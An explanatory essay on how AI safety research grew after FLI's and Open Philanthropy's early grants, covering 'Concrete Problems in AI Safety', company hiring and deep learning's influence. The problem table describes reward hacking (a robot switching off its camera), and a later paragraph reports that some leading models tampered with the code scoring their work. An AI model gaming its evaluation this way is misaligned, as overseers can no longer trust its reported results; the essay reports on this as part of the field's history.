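FHI has closed and MIRI has turned to policy. Losing both in 2014 would have ended nearly all organised research on AI safety, but by 2024 so many other groups existed that it made little difference to the amount of technical work. This is good evidence that the field no longer depends on its founders.

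The early funders deserve some credit for this resilience. Russell's center is still running, and METR and Transluce grew out of the work of people FLI had funded. New institutions with independent funding can also rely on people trained with the earlier money. The British government's institute had no financial tie to FLI or Open Philanthropy, but it hired as its chief scientist Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on OpenAI's safety team during Open Philanthropy's grant.

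### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

A field also needs problems that researchers in different places share. In June 2016 Amodei (then at Google), Christiano, Steinhardt, Chris Olah, John Schulman and Dan Mané published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Timelines Wiki calls a landmark. The paper used the example of a cleaning robot to explain five problems, and FLI had already funded related work on all of them.

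| Problem | Example | Related FLI project |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful side effects | The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route | Weld: planning software that avoids harm |
| Reward hacking | It is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera | MIRI: systems that don't push a flawed goal to the limit |
| Scalable oversight | It can't ask its owner about every object it might throw away | Christiano: predicting an absent supervisor's decisions |
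| Safe exploration | It tries new ways to mop, and puts a wet mop in a power socket | Dietterich: ruling out unsafe plans first |
| Distribution shift | It learned to clean in a factory and now works in an office | Liang and Ziebart: predictions in unfamiliar conditions |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" took none of its five problems from MIRI's mathematical program. A machine learning researcher could start on any of them with ordinary methods, without first accepting an argument about superintelligence. The paper also gave students a list of problems to show a sceptical supervisor. FLI's call for proposals, which used broad terms such as "robust" and "beneficial" AI, had not given them one.

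"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", one of the field's best-known papers, lists Christiano's FLI grant as a source of support, so part of his $50,000 helped to produce it. FLI can claim a small share of the credit. Most of the other authors worked at Google or OpenAI, and the six authors included all four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, who had been discussing these problems with each other for some time.

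The list did not unite the field immediately. In February 2017 Farquhar still considered MIRI's program the largest coherent one, and thought the field needed more senior academics to take up the new agenda. Later that year, DeepMind researchers published eight small test environments, four of which corresponded to problems on the list. The researchers included Leike, Everitt and FLI co-founder Victoria Krakovna.

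By 2021 researchers' priorities had shifted. Open Philanthropy's deep learning grants covered interpretability (working out what happens inside a network), measuring and forecasting risks, better human feedback, and honest AI. Only human feedback closely matches one of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016). Reward hacking, another of the five, has become more important in practice, and in 2025 METR reported that some leading models tampered with the code that scored their work. The paper gave the field a lasting shared vocabulary, even though most researchers moved on to other problems.

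### Four other reasons the field might have grown

The grants are only one possible reason for the field's growth. The other explanations lead to different predictions, which can be partly checked against the dates and people's own accounts.

| Explanation | What should have happened if it is right |
|---|---|
| Deep learning advanced | Safety research grew after major advances and turned to neural networks |
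| Companies hired safety researchers | Growth started inside companies and continued after the grants ended |
| The public became alarmed | Interest rose after books, letters and headlines, including among people without grants |
| Later grants were much larger | Most growth came after 2018, among people the first funders had not paid |

Progress in deep learning is one explanation for the field's growth, and it fits what researchers now study. FLI spent about 2 percent of its money on projects mainly about deep learning, while safety researchers in 2026 study little else. The explanation also fits what some prominent newcomers have said. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning whose interest in safety did not come from a safety grant, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks. He said that recent systems had changed his mind about how soon machines might surpass people.

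Bengio has described a similar change after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. He already had Open Philanthropy's money for safety research, but he made the subject his main work only then. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build safer AI systems, with FLI, Open Philanthropy and Tallinn among its donors. The earlier grant may have made him readier to change, but by his own account he changed because of the technology.

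But progress in AI does not explain everything, because investment in AI did not automatically lead to funding for safety. Deep learning was already advancing quickly in 2014, when technical safety research still had less than $1 million a year. AI Impacts gives a provisional figure of about $5 billion for investment in AI startups in 2016, when the whole safety field spent $6.56 million.

Company spending may also explain why the field lasted. By Farquhar's estimate, companies were spending $700,000 on technical safety research in 2015, before FLI's grantees had spent anything. That figure is too high because of his error about OpenAI, but most of it was spending by DeepMind and Google Brain. Companies also kept hiring after 2018, which fits this explanation. But their early teams drew heavily on MIRI, FHI and FLI, which donors had supported. Company salaries explain why so many researchers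 moved to companies, but they explain much less about why there were trained people to hire.

In *The AI Safety Landscape*, a blog post, the investor Peter (2016) wrote that mainstream AI researchers had taken up a subject that almost nobody outside MIRI had been interested in two and a half years earlier. He thought Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had set off much of the change. The dates support him, because the book and the open letter both came before Musk's gift. About 300 teams applied to FLI within six weeks of its call, so many researchers had at least some interest before anyone paid them.

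The effects of Bostrom's book and the grants are hard to separate. The book helped persuade Open Philanthropy to take the subject seriously, and Musk gave his money after leading researchers signed the letter. Public concern therefore helped the field partly through these grants. By 2017, Open Philanthropy had the impression that press articles had become more accurate and more sympathetic, but it did not know how far the FLI competition was responsible.

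Most of the field's growth came after 2018, when grants were larger, and most recipients in the 2021 competition had no close connection to the early grantees. But larger grants were not the only reason people were interested. Open Philanthropy's small fellowship program was attracting hundreds of applicants before ChatGPT, though some surely wanted the stipend more than the subject. A funder also could not have awarded large grants to alignment researchers in 2021 if nobody had trained them earlier.

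The later growth therefore had several causes, and deep learning probably contributed more than the first grants did. The field grew from 25 technical researchers in 2016 to 600 in 2025, or about 42 percent a year. Without FLI's projects, it might have been 27 percent smaller in 2016. By a rough calculation, a field of that size growing at the same rate would have reached 600 about 11 months later.

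The real delay could have been shorter, because companies were hiring anyway and some grantees would have found other money. It could have been longer if the grants made the subject respectable enough for students and professors to enter it, because a field with fewer teachers grows more slowly. Interviews with people who entered the field between 2015 and 2018 would help settle this. A researcher could ask what they read, whom they met and who paid them before they decided to work on safety, and check the dates.
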